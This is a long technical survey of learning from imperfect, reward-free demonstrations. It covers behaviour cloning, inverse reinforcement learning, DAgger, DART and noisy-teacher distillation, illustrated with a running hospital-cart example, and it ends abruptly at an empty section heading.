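# Learning from imperfect demonstrations without reward labels: behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning

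## Imitating a fallible demonstrator without rewards

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of someone, or something, doing it. In reinforcement learning, the program instead acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, distinguishes the two by their feedback, which is a reward signal in reinforcement learning and the discrepancy between the program's behaviour and the demonstration in imitation learning. Demonstrations are attractive where nobody can write down a good reward. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

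People make mistakes when they demonstrate a task, and a recording without a score does not show where the mistakes are. The two main methods for learning from such recordings are behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and then optimises that. Most papers call the source of the recordings an "expert", which suggests someone who performs the task as well as possible. "Demonstrator" is the safer word, because much of the theory does not require optimal performance. For example, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) stress in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that their expert is an arbitrary policy, "not assumed to be optimal".

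### A cart, a tunnel and a courtyard

Suppose a porter steers a hospital cart by remote control to carry blood samples from a ward to a laboratory. Outside the ward, the route splits into a fast service tunnel and a slow courtyard path. A sample that comes through the tunnel arrives fresh and earns 100 points, while one that comes through the courtyard earns 40. If the cart runs off the path onto the lawn, it gets stuck and earns nothing. The porter never steers it onto the lawn, but takes the tunnel on only half of the trips.

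The fork, the tunnel, the path and the lawn are states, and the steering commands are actions. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$; the porter's policy at the fork gives one half to each route. One trip is an episode, and the number of steps in it is the horizon. The return is the total reward over an episode. (Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which the cart can do without.) The expected return of a policy is $J(\pi)$, so the porter has

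$$J = \tfrac12 \cdot 100 + \tfrac12 \cdot 40 = 70,$$

while the best policy, which always takes the tunnel, has 100.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state. For the porter at the fork, $V$ is 70, $Q$ is 100 for the tunnel and 40 for the courtyard, and the advantages are +30 and −30. With these advantages, a learner could choose the tunnel without imitating the porter, but reward-free demonstrations record only states and actions.

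### Copying the actions

Behaviour cloning turns the recordings into an ordinary supervised learning problem, with the state as input and the demonstrator's action as the label. In the form that both Foster and colleagues and Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, analyse, the learner picks

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{h=1}^{H} -\log \pi\big(a_h^{(i)} \mid s_h^{(i)}\big),$$

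where $n$ is the number of recorded episodes, $H$ the horizon, and $\Pi$ the set of policies the learner can represent, for example every setting of a neural network's weights. This is the log-likelihood loss. Its minimiser is the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable.

Suppose five of the learner's twelve recorded trips went through the tunnel. If $p$ is the clone's probability of choosing the tunnel, the loss at the fork is $-5\log p - 7\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 5/12$. The clone's expected return is then $\tfrac{5}{12}\cdot 100 + \tfrac{7}{12}\cdot 40 = 65$. The clone learned this policy from the recordings alone, without a map of the hospital, a simulator, or practice with the cart.

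Histories of behaviour cloning usually begin with ALVINN, a road-following network built at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, trained the first version without a human demonstrator, using 1,200 computer-generated road images, each labelled with the steering direction that would bring the vehicle to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The network then steered a converted van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), Pomerleau trained the network to imitate a person, with the live camera image as input and the driver's current steering direction as the label. About five minutes of driving was enough to train it, and the van went on to reach 20 miles per hour.

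Pomerleau also ran into the method's best-known weakness, which is that a person who drives down the middle of the road never shows how to get back to it. To address this, he shifted and rotated each image in software to make fourteen extra views in which the van appeared out of place, and corrected the steering label for each. The hospital recordings have the same gap, since no trip touches the lawn and a clone that swerves onto it has no example to follow. Compounding error is the growth of small imitation mistakes as they lead the learner into states like this one, which the demonstrations do not cover.

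### Inferring the purpose

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer a reward function that would explain them. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) traces the idea to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms for extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior" and found that many reward functions fit any given behaviour.

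Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this to obtain a policy. They wanted such a method because they could both drive but could not write down a reward for driving well. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$. A feature might record whether the car has just hit another, or which lane it is in. The expected return of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ contains the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. A policy with the same expected feature totals as the demonstrator therefore has the same expected return, whatever the true weights are.

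The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest possible margin, then uses reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for those weights. It adds this policy to the collection and repeats until the margin falls below a tolerance $\epsilon$. Some mixture of the collected policies then performs within about $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator on the true reward, even though the algorithm may never have found that reward.

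Abbeel and Ng tested inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in a highway simulator, with two minutes of demonstration for each of five driving styles. The "nice" driver put avoiding collisions first, and the "nasty" driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced every style. The weight it used for collisions was −0.08 for the nice driver and +0.23 for the nasty one. IRL therefore recovers a demonstrator's purpose whether or not that purpose is good.

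IRL is more demanding than cloning because of its reinforcement learning step. To compute the best policy for a guessed reward, the program must know where each action leads or be able to try it out, so most IRL methods need a model of the environment or a simulator as well as the recordings. One exception is an algorithm in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), which works offline, from recorded data. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* cites theoretical work from 2021 in which methods with access to a simulator, or to a demonstrator who could answer questions, could produce better imitators than methods with recordings alone.

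The result of applying IRL to the porter's trips depends on how the method interprets the porter's inconsistency. With one feature for each route, Abbeel and Ng's mixture would match the recorded frequencies, five tunnel trips to seven courtyard trips, and score 65 like the clone. A program that assumed the more common choice was the more rewarding one would always take the courtyard and score 40. If the twelve trips had split seven to five in favour of the tunnel, the same program would have scored 100. Optimising an inferred reward can therefore make a learner perform much better or much worse than its demonstrator. Kim and colleagues describe the worse case in general terms, noting that fitting a reward by maximum likelihood tends to favour whatever the demonstrators did often, including their frequent mistakes.

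### The two parts of the shortfall

Write $\pi^*$ for the best policy, $\pi_D$ for the demonstrator's and $\hat\pi$ for the learner's. Adding and subtracting the demonstrator's return gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;=\; \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_D)}_{\text{demonstrator's own gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{J(\pi_D) - J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{imitation error}}.$$

For the cloned cart, this is $100 - 65 = 30 + 5$. The 30 is the demonstrator's suboptimality gap, the return of the best policy minus the return of the demonstrator's. The 5 is what *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) calls the imitation gap, and most of the theory of imitation concerns only this gap. Many papers write $\pi^*$ for the demonstrator, so a bound that appears to be relative to the best policy actually covers only the imitation gap.

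More recordings shrink the 5. With 1,200 trips in place of twelve, the tunnel's share would typically fall within a percentage point or two of one half, and the clone's return within about a point of 70. (A lucky dozen with seven tunnel trips would have produced a clone worth 75, so at a single fork the error can go either way. Errors that end on the lawn only ever cost.)

Lowering the cloning loss does not change the 30, as a short proof in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) shows. The expected loss is the sum of the demonstrator's own randomness, which no learner can reduce, and a divergence between the two policies that is zero only when they agree. If the learner's policy class contains the demonstrator's policy, the loss is lowest when the clone matches the demonstrator, and the two then produce the same distribution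 of episodes. At the fork, the minimum is $\log 2$, or 0.693, and the clone trained on twelve trips has a loss of 0.707. Reducing its loss to the minimum yields a cart worth 70.

Sometimes more data does not reduce even the 5, because the learner cannot represent what the demonstrator does. Sriraman and colleagues mention a person who perceives more of the scene than the robot's sensors record.

The identity also holds for IRL, but the second term can be negative, because a learner that optimises a well-chosen reward may outperform the demonstrator. Not every version of IRL is designed to outperform the demonstrator. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the method as finding a reward whose near-optimal policy imitates the demonstrator, so success under that definition again means a return of 70.

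### Where the demonstrator's gap comes from

Whether a learner without rewards can do anything about the 30 depends on why the porter takes the courtyard. Several different porters would produce the same average.

One porter always means to take the tunnel but sometimes presses the wrong button. Sriraman and colleagues model such random slips as $\pi_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu$, where the demonstrator follows a good policy $\pi^*$ but switches to a noise policy $\nu$ with probability $\eta$. They grade the learner against $\pi^*$, which is a harder target than the noisy policy it observes. If the porter slipped on one trip in five, the recordings would show the tunnel 80% of the time, and both the porter and a faithful clone would score 88. A learner that knew the errors were occasional slips could take the most common action at the fork and score 100 without seeing any rewards. When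 half the trips are slips, as here, the learner can't tell from the recordings which route the porter intended.

A second porter wrongly believes that the tunnel floods in wet weather, and it rains on half the days. This mistake is systematic, so the recordings consistently show the porter taking the tunnel on dry days and the courtyard on wet ones. The most common action in the rain is therefore the wrong one, and more data only reinforces the error. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this structured suboptimality in *Imitating the Imperfect*. They compare nine imitation methods and class four, including behaviour cloning, as unable to handle it. Another of the four estimates each demonstrator's skill but models errors as actions chosen uniformly at random, whereas the porter's false belief produces the same error whenever it rains.

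A third porter knows the tunnel is better but lacks the skill to get the cart round its narrow bend. The courtyard can then be a sensible choice for the porter but a poor one for a machine with steadier control. The demonstrator can also be software. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) deals with learners that copy the output of optimisation software, which is imperfect because the software uses heuristics, runs under time limits and accepts answers that are only close to the best. IRL looks most promising for demonstrators like these, because their aim is sound and only their execution falls short. Abbeel and Ng assumed such a demonstrator, one who tries to maximise a reward "without necessarily succeeding", but they guarantee performance only at roughly the demonstrator's level.

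Finally, there may be two porters, one who always takes the tunnel and one who never does. Pan and colleagues describe such a mixture by giving each demonstrator $i$ an expertise level $\alpha_i$, the probability that any recorded state and action came from the optimal policy. The two porters have levels 1 and 0. If the recordings carry the porters' names, a program can separate the two habits, but the names do not identify the better one. Pan and colleagues train on demonstrator identity, and they need at least one query to an expert to determine which group of actions is good. Kim and colleagues instead require a declared limit on how suboptimal each demonstrator is. Both methods use some information about quality from outside the recordings, whereas the treatment of slips relied on an assumption about the form of the errors. Such information or assumptions are necessary because the states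 and actions alone are compatible with a porter who is right to prefer the courtyard.

### Where rewards enter

The reward itself is the most direct source of information beyond the demonstrations, and papers on "learning from demonstrations" differ in whether and when their methods use it.

In the strictest setting, the program receives no reward at any stage. Abbeel and Ng write this as MDP\R, a Markov decision process (the standard formal model of states, actions and rewards) with the reward removed. The program may have a simulator of the hospital, but not one that gives rewards. Cloning on its own and IRL in its usual form both fit this setting.

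Other work pretrains the learner on reward-free demonstrations, then fine-tunes it by letting it practise with rewards. Once the cart's trips earn points, the tunnel's advantage shows up within a few runs and the gap of 30 can close. The main questions are then how much practice the demonstrations save and whether a poor start does lasting harm. The clone's return of 65 may matter less than the fact that it tries the tunnel on five trips in twelve, since a clone of a porter who never used the tunnel would never try it. This is a matter of coverage, meaning whether the data, or the policy, gives enough probability to the actions that matter.

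In *Pretraining Deep Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Algorithms With Expert Demonstrations*, Zhang and Ma (2018) argue that IRL methods treat the demonstrator as optimal because they have no task reward, whereas a learner that will receive rewards need only assume that the demonstrator is currently better than it is. They therefore use the demonstrations only for a limited period at the start of training, before the learner has had time to catch up.

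In a third body of work, the demonstrations include rewards, as if the porter's log listed 100 or 40 beside every trip. A program could then compare the two routes from the log and choose the tunnel without any practice. This approach is usually called offline reinforcement learning, and its success is not evidence that the same demonstrations would have been enough without the rewards.

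## Proofs about behaviour cloning from imperfect demonstrators

Most proofs about behaviour cloning bound only the imitation error, the 5 points by which the cloned cart falls short of the porter. The bounds depend on the number of recorded episodes, $n$, and the horizon, $H$, which matters because one wrong steering command can spoil every later step. A few newer proofs concern a harder target, the better policy that the demonstrator intends but does not always carry out, for which the horizon can matter far more.

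### The quadratic bound

Suppose the cart now earns one point for every step it stays on the path, so a faultless trip earns $H$ points. Suppose also that at each step, in the states the porter visits, the clone has a probability $\epsilon$ of choosing a wrong action. In the worst case, the first wrong action puts the cart on the lawn for good. If that happens at step $h$, the cart loses the remaining $H-h+1$ points, so

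$$J(\pi_D) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} \epsilon\,(H-h+1) \;=\; \epsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}.$$

With an error rate of 1%, such a cart loses 10.9 points on average over a 50-step trip and 37.2 over a 100-step trip. If each mistake lost the cart only one point, the average losses would be 0.5 and 1.

Foster and colleagues trace this argument to a 2010 paper by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, who also showed that an environment with only three states can make the loss grow this fast. More data lowers $\epsilon$. If the learner chooses among $|\Pi|$ policies by counting wrong actions, its error rate falls roughly as $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where $\delta$ is the probability of an unlucky dataset. The resulting bound on the imitation error is of order

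$$R\,H\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward an episode can yield. When every step can earn a point, $R$ equals $H$ and the bound grows with $H^2$.

### Querying the demonstrator with DAgger

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, addresses the problem by collecting labels for the states the learner itself reaches. The cart drives under its current policy, and the porter states which way they would have steered in each state. The learner adds these labelled states to its data, retrains and drives again. The data can then include examples of how to steer when the cart drifts towards the lawn, which ordinary recordings lack.

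For a deterministic demonstrator, the imitation error is then of order $\mu H \log|\Pi| / n$. The recoverability parameter $\mu$ is the most that a single wrong action can reduce the total reward if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If the porter can steer the cart back onto the path within a step or two, $\mu$ is a point or two and the error grows only linearly with the horizon. If the cart sticks in the grass, $\mu$ is close to $H$ and the bound is quadratic again. The definition uses the demonstrator's own value function, so $\mu$ also depends on the porter's skill, and a porter who cannot reverse off the grass cannot teach the learner how to recover there.

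DAgger needs a demonstrator who stays available during training, so recordings alone are not enough. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) add in *DART* that people find it tedious to correct a robot they are not controlling, that the robot has to visit bad and possibly dangerous states, and that repeated retraining is slow. When they trained a simulated humanoid, the policies DAgger ran while collecting data earned over 80% less reward than the demonstrator.

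### A bound without the horizon

Foster and colleagues showed that much of cloning's apparent disadvantage came from the choice of loss and the way earlier authors had analysed it. If the demonstrator is deterministic and the learner minimises the log-likelihood loss, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi_D) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.01$, about 1,530 recordings guarantee a clone that performs within $0.1R$ of the demonstrator, whether an episode lasts 50 steps or 5,000.

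The bound assumes realisability, meaning that $\Pi$ contains the demonstrator's policy. It is independent of the horizon $H$ only if $R$ and $\log|\Pi|$ both stay fixed as episodes get longer. $R$ stays fixed when a trip either succeeds or fails, but if every step earns a point, $R = H$ and the bound grows linearly with $H$. $\log|\Pi|$ stays fixed for a neural network that uses the same weights at every step, but grows with $H$ for a learner with a separate policy for each step.

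The proof works with whole episodes. The environment's transition probabilities are the same for every candidate policy, so the policy with the lowest log loss is also the one under which the recorded episodes are most probable. Standard results on maximum likelihood then bound the distance between the clone's distribution of episodes and the demonstrator's. The distance in question is the squared Hellinger distance,

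$$D(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_{\tau} \Big(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)}\Big)^2,$$

where $\tau$ runs over episodes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same episode. With a fixed policy class, this distance shrinks as $1/n$ however long the episodes are.

The last step is to show that a small distance implies a small loss of reward. We can follow the porter and ask in every state what the clone would do, or follow the clone and ask what the porter would do. The two trips are identical until the first disagreement, so the probability of at least one disagreement is the same on both. This removes the factor of $H$ that the older analysis needed to get from mistakes in the porter's states to losses in the clone's states. The clone loses reward only on trips with a disagreement, and at most $R$ on each.

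Foster and colleagues also proved that, on some problems with per-step rewards, every method has an error of at least order $H/n$, even if it can query the demonstrator and mistakes are easy to recover from. In this setting, DAgger has a general advantage only for special policy classes, such as those with separate parameters for each step. In their experiments, they cloned demonstrators trained by reinforcement learning to control a simulated walking robot and to play the Atari game BeamRider. With rewards normalised, the clones lost no more reward on long episodes than on short ones.

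Inconsistent demonstrators are harder to copy. If the demonstrator randomises, the leading term of the bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\big[A^{\pi_D}(s_h,a_h)^2\big],$$

up to a constant, so the error shrinks with $\sqrt n$ rather than with $n$. The quantity $\sigma^2$ sums the squared advantages of the demonstrator's own actions. In the original scoring, the porter's advantages at the fork are +30 and −30, so $\sigma = 30$. With twelve recordings, $30/\sqrt{12}$ is about 8.7, which is also the standard deviation of the clone's return around 70. With 1,200 recordings it is about 0.9.

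None of this requires a good demonstrator, because the guarantee is only that the clone will match whatever it copies. A porter who always takes the courtyard has $\sigma = 0$ and is therefore easier to clone than one who alternates, but the clone will reliably score 40. The learner also cannot safely ignore any of the demonstrator's habits. Foster and colleagues show that for any two policies that produce different episodes, there is a reward function under which their scores differ by about as much as the bound allows, and a learner without rewards cannot rule that function out.

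The guarantee also assumes that the clone acts in the same environment as the demonstrator. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) obtains horizon-free bounds for a changed environment by letting the learner stop when its demonstrations no longer determine what to do.

### Demonstrators who slip at any step

Sriraman and colleagues ask how much data a learner needs to match the clean policy $\pi^*$ when the demonstrator slips into the noise policy $\nu$ with probability $\eta$. In the earlier example, the porter slipped once per trip, at the fork. Here the demonstrator can slip at every step, and a slip changes where the cart goes next.

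They begin by making the problem easy. The learner knows $\eta$ and $\nu$ in advance, so it can compute what each candidate policy would look like with the noise added and choose the candidate whose noisy version best fits the recordings. If the clean policy is deterministic, their theorem gives

$$D\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}, \mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\big) \;\lesssim\; (1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

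where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant. (The informal version in the paper's introduction has $\log|\Pi|$ and the target accuracy inside the exponent. In the formal theorem the exponent is $H+2$ alone.) Compared with clean recordings, the learner may need $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$ times as many. With $\eta = 0.1$, that factor is about 240 for 50 steps, 46,000 for 100 steps and 1.75 billion for 200. With $\eta = 0.01$ and 50 steps it is only 1.7, so the trouble starts when slips become frequent enough for a typical episode to contain several.

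Sriraman and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in the worst case, because on some problems any offline learner needs on the order of $(1-\eta)^{-(H+1)}$ episodes. In a cart version of their construction, the path has 49 steps and ends at two doors, and the porter means to take the left one. Any slip along the path sends the cart onto the lawn, where it stays, and a slip at the doors sends it through one of them at random. The learner must choose between two candidate policies that differ only at the doors.

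If the porter never slipped, one recording would be enough to identify the preferred door. With $\eta = 0.1$, only one trip in 175 reaches the doors, and about one in 194 has no slips. Trips that don't reach the doors end on the lawn, and their recordings look the same whichever door the porter prefers.

Taking the most frequent action worked when slips happened only at the fork, but it does not help here. The most frequent action at the doors is the right one, since 95% of the carts that reach them go left, but hardly any carts do reach them. A set of 100 recordings has a 56% chance of containing no trip that reaches the doors, and then it contains no actions to count there. Averaging over many recordings removes slips only in states that the recordings reach.

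The construction is a worst case. It assumes that a slip makes the rest of the trip uninformative and that the important decision comes late in the trip. If the porter could steer the cart back off the lawn, many of the flawed trips would still show which door to take.

### Asking a demonstrator who slips

The exponential factor disappears if the learner can query the noisy demonstrator during the learner's own trips. The cart drives itself, and the porter says at each step how they would steer. One answer in ten is a slip, but the cart does not act on the answers, so each slip makes one label wrong without affecting the rest of the trip. Sriraman and colleagues show that, for a deterministic clean policy, the noise then multiplies the error by only $(1-\eta)^{-2}$, about 1.2 when $\eta$ is 0.1, regardless of the horizon.

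Their algorithm, NAIL, starts with equal weight on every candidate policy. In each round it runs the current weighted mixture, asks the noisy demonstrator for an action in every state visited, and raises the weight of the candidates whose noisy versions best predicted the answers. To get within $\epsilon$ of the clean policy in squared Hellinger distance, it needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^2 \log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2 (1-\eta)^2}$$

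rounds, even if the clean policy itself randomises. Sriraman and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid some growth with $H$ in this general case, though their lower bound grows with $H$ rather than $H^2$.

The polynomial bound with queries can be larger than the exponential offline bound for the same general case. The offline bound contains $\big((1-\eta)^{-H}-1\big)/\big(\eta(1-\eta)\big)$ where the formula above has $H^2/(1-\eta)^2$. Ignoring constants, with $\eta = 0.1$ and 50 steps these come to about 2,100 and 3,100, so the bounds show no gain from queries. At 100 steps they are about 418,000 and 12,300.

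A second algorithm, NAILGUN, does not need to know the noise. It requires a deterministic clean policy, a noise rate of at most $\alpha$, and a noise policy that never gives any single action a probability above $\rho$, with $\alpha(1+\rho) < 1$. Under the last condition, the lowest probability the right action can have, $1-\alpha$, exceeds the highest probability noise can give a wrong one, $\alpha\rho$. The right action is therefore the most frequent answer in every state, and the learner can identify it by counting answers if it can collect them in the states where it needs them. The porter who slips into the courtyard on half of the trips has $\alpha = \tfrac12$ and $\rho = 1$, so $\alpha(1+\rho) = 1$ and the condition just fails. When the condition holds, the number of rounds is of order $\log|\Pi| / \big(\epsilon\,(1-\alpha(1+\rho))^2\big)$, which does not depend on the horizon.

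Queries do not correct systematic errors such as the porter's belief that the tunnel floods, because the answers repeat the error.

### Tests on addition and word problems

Sriraman and colleagues tested these predictions with language models, using a "teacher" model as the demonstrator and a "student" model as the learner. Cloning means training the student on text the teacher generated. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher gives feedback on each token (a word or piece of a word). The experimental versions of NAIL use gradient descent instead of weights on policies. They differ from standard on-policy distillation mainly in that the student always picks its most probable token instead of sampling at random.

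The first task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out every running total. The teacher was a small transformer that solved the task almost perfectly until the experimenters replaced each of its tokens with a random digit 20% of the time. After the first wrong total, all later totals were random. About 0.3% of its solutions contained no error. The student that cloned these solutions learned nothing useful from three million examples, while both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. Without these replacements, cloning learned fastest, as the theory of Foster and colleagues predicts.

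Standard on-policy distillation also failed with the noisy teacher, although it too uses the teacher's feedback on the student's own text. Random sampling led the student into wrong totals of its own, after which the teacher's feedback was random. Querying the demonstrator in the learner's states is therefore not enough if the learner keeps reaching states where the demonstrator's feedback is useless. The experimenters designed the noise to be this destructive and describe it as a pessimistic model. In shorter or less noisy versions of the task, a little noise sometimes made cloning faster or more accurate than it was with clean data, presumably because the student saw some unusual states.

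The second task was GSM-8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The teacher was the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and the student was the 270-million-parameter version, which solved 9% of the problems before training. To make the teacher noisy, the experimenters raised its temperature, which controls how randomly a model samples, from 1 to 4. The teacher's accuracy fell from 60% to zero, and its text often degenerated into random characters. Cloning and standard distillation then left the student at or near zero. A version of NAIL in which the teacher scores the student's tokens raised the student's accuracy above 9%. According to the paper's main text, only this version was effective, but its appendix reports that the other version, which trains on tokens sampled from the teacher, also passed 9%.

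A student can improve by learning from a teacher that gets every answer wrong. The version that worked used the probabilities that the teacher assigned to the student's tokens, which can favour sensible text even when samples from the same distribution are useless. Recordings of a person do not include such probabilities.

With the clean teacher, every method that used the student's own text beat cloning on GSM-8K, which did not happen in the addition task. Noise can't explain that difference. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that the small student probably cannot represent the teacher's policy, which violates an assumption of the horizon-free bound.

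### Demonstrators that the learner cannot represent

A policy class that does not contain the demonstrator's policy is called misspecified. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask how close a learner can then come to the best policy it is able to represent. They look for guarantees of the form

$$D\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}, \mathbb{P}^{\pi_D}\big) \;\le\; C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(\mathbb{P}^{\pi}, \mathbb{P}^{\pi_D}\big) + \text{an error that vanishes as } n \text{ grows}.$$

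If $C$ is 1, the clone ends up as close to the demonstrator as the policy class allows. For cloning with log loss, $C$ can grow in proportion to $H$. If the best available policy is at a distance of 0.001 from the demonstrator, then over 500 steps the clone's distance may be of order 0.5, however many recordings it has.

Log loss can cause a worse problem, because it is infinite for any policy that gives zero probability to a recorded action. Suppose one candidate policy drives just as the porter does but never sounds the horn, and the porter once sounded it by accident. That single press rules the candidate out, and the learner may end up with a policy that gives some probability to sounding the horn but drives badly. Recordings of fallible people are likely to contain such rare, odd actions. Rohatgi and colleagues reduce the damage by smoothing the loss, but their method requires the probabilities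 that the demonstrator gave to its actions.

They then prove that the growth with $H$ affects every method that minimises a sum of per-step losses, including those that query the demonstrator as DAgger does. A method that compares distributions over whole episodes can keep $C$ constant, but it has to solve a minimisation and a maximisation at once, which is impractical for large models. They also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can remove the growth entirely for one simple family of models. These are worst-case results, so they are consistent with the advantage of querying on GSM-8K but do not explain it.

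A common cause of misspecification is that the demonstrator sees more than the learner. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studies demonstrators that know the full state of a simulator and learners that receive only observations such as camera images. It defines the decodability error at a step as the average probability that the learner's best guess of the true state is wrong, given everything it has observed so far. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, a learner that tracks these probabilities correctly can keep its reward within twice the sum of the decodability errors of the demonstrator's reward. Over 50 steps, an error of 0.1% per step limits the shortfall to 0.1, but an error of 1% limits it only to 1, which the range of rewards already guarantees.

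Such a demonstrator also never needs to look around. A porter who knows what is behind every corner does not slow down to check, so the recordings contain no examples of checking. The cart may need to check because it has only one camera.

In simulated walking tasks, Song and colleagues found that imitation became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as they added randomness to the motors, and that the demonstrator trained for the actual task was not always the best to imitate. Training the demonstrator with extra motor noise could produce a better student, which then also predicted the demonstrator's actions more accurately. A demonstrator's own return therefore doesn't fully measure how useful its recordings are.

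### Continuous actions

The horizon-free proof depends on the probability that two policies choose identical actions throughout an episode. This works for discrete actions such as left and right, but if the action is a steering angle, a clone that is off by a hundredth of a degree disagrees at every step. Its performance then depends on whether these small errors grow over the episode.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) summarises lower bounds that Max Simchowitz and colleagues proved the same year. In some problems with continuous states and actions, the clone's error on its own trips is at least $C^H$ times its error on the demonstrator's trips, where $H$ is the number of steps and $C$ is a constant above 1. If $C$ were 1.1, a small error would grow at least 117-fold over 50 steps and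 nearly 14,000-fold over 100.

The demonstrators in these problems act deterministically and smoothly, and they recover from disturbances. But their demonstrations contain too little information about how to correct the deviations that a clone will produce. If the effects of a disturbance would die out even without correction, the lower bound covers only learners whose policies are smooth, depend only on the current state and add the same randomness in every state. If the environment is unstable without correction, the bound covers every possible way of learning from the demonstrations.

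Zhang and colleagues analyse a remedy for each case. In the stable environment, the learner can use action chunking, which means predicting a sequence of actions and carrying it out without looking at the state in between. Errors then have fewer opportunities to feed back into the policy. In the unstable environment, the recordings have to change. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is enough to add random noise to the demonstrator's actions while collecting some of the recordings. The demonstrator does not have to answer queries about the learner's trips.

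### Noise added on purpose

Noise ruins the recordings of Sriraman and colleagues but rescues those of Zhang and colleagues because the learner receives different labels in the two cases. When the porter's finger slips, the cart swerves and the recording lists the swerve as the action to copy. In DART, the method of Laskey and colleagues, a computer disturbs the command on its way to the robot, but the recording keeps the command the demonstrator intended. If the disturbance pushes the cart towards the lawn, the porter steers back, and the learner gets a correct example from a state that an undisturbed trip would never have reached.

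| Source of the noise | Does it move the robot? | Does it enter the labels? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips in ordinary recordings | Yes | Yes | Data needs can grow exponentially with the horizon |
| Slips in answers about the learner's own trips | No | Yes | Growth is polynomial, or absent if the clean policy is deterministic |
| Disturbances injected during collection | Yes | No | Correct labels cover more states |

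DART chooses the disturbances to resemble the errors the learner will make. It collects some demonstrations, trains a first policy, measures how that policy's actions differ from the demonstrator's, and injects noise of the same shape into the next round. Laskey and colleagues tested it with four people who taught a robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a cluttered cupboard. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more under each method. The robot succeeded in 49% of attempts when trained by plain cloning and 79% when trained with DART. Doubling the noise lowered DART's success rate to 72%, possibly because it disturbed the people as well as the robot.

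In simulation, DART matched DAgger without making the robot perform much worse during data collection. For the humanoid, the noise reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5%. Laskey and colleagues note that injected noise doesn't help if the learner can represent the demonstrator perfectly and has enough data, which is consistent with the horizon-free result. The noise also doesn't reduce the demonstrator's own gap, since the labels record the actions the porter intended, including mistaken ones.

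The two groups disagree about how carefully one has to choose the noise. Laskey and colleagues found that equal noise in every direction performed poorly and produced unsafe policies, and concluded that the noise needs tuning. Zhang and colleagues prove that equal noise in every direction is sufficient, and in their humanoid experiments it was more reliable than DART or DAgger. The scale of the noise may explain some of the disagreement, because Laskey and colleagues used one arbitrary level for every robot.

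## Proofs about inferring rewards from imperfect demonstrators

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could improve on cloning a flawed demonstrator, but only with a further assumption about the reward or about the demonstrator's mistakes. A program that knew the true rewards could plan its own route instead of copying the porter's. But standard IRL searches for a reward under which the recorded behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal. If the porter always takes the courtyard, it returns a reward that favours the courtyard.

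### Rewards that fit any behaviour

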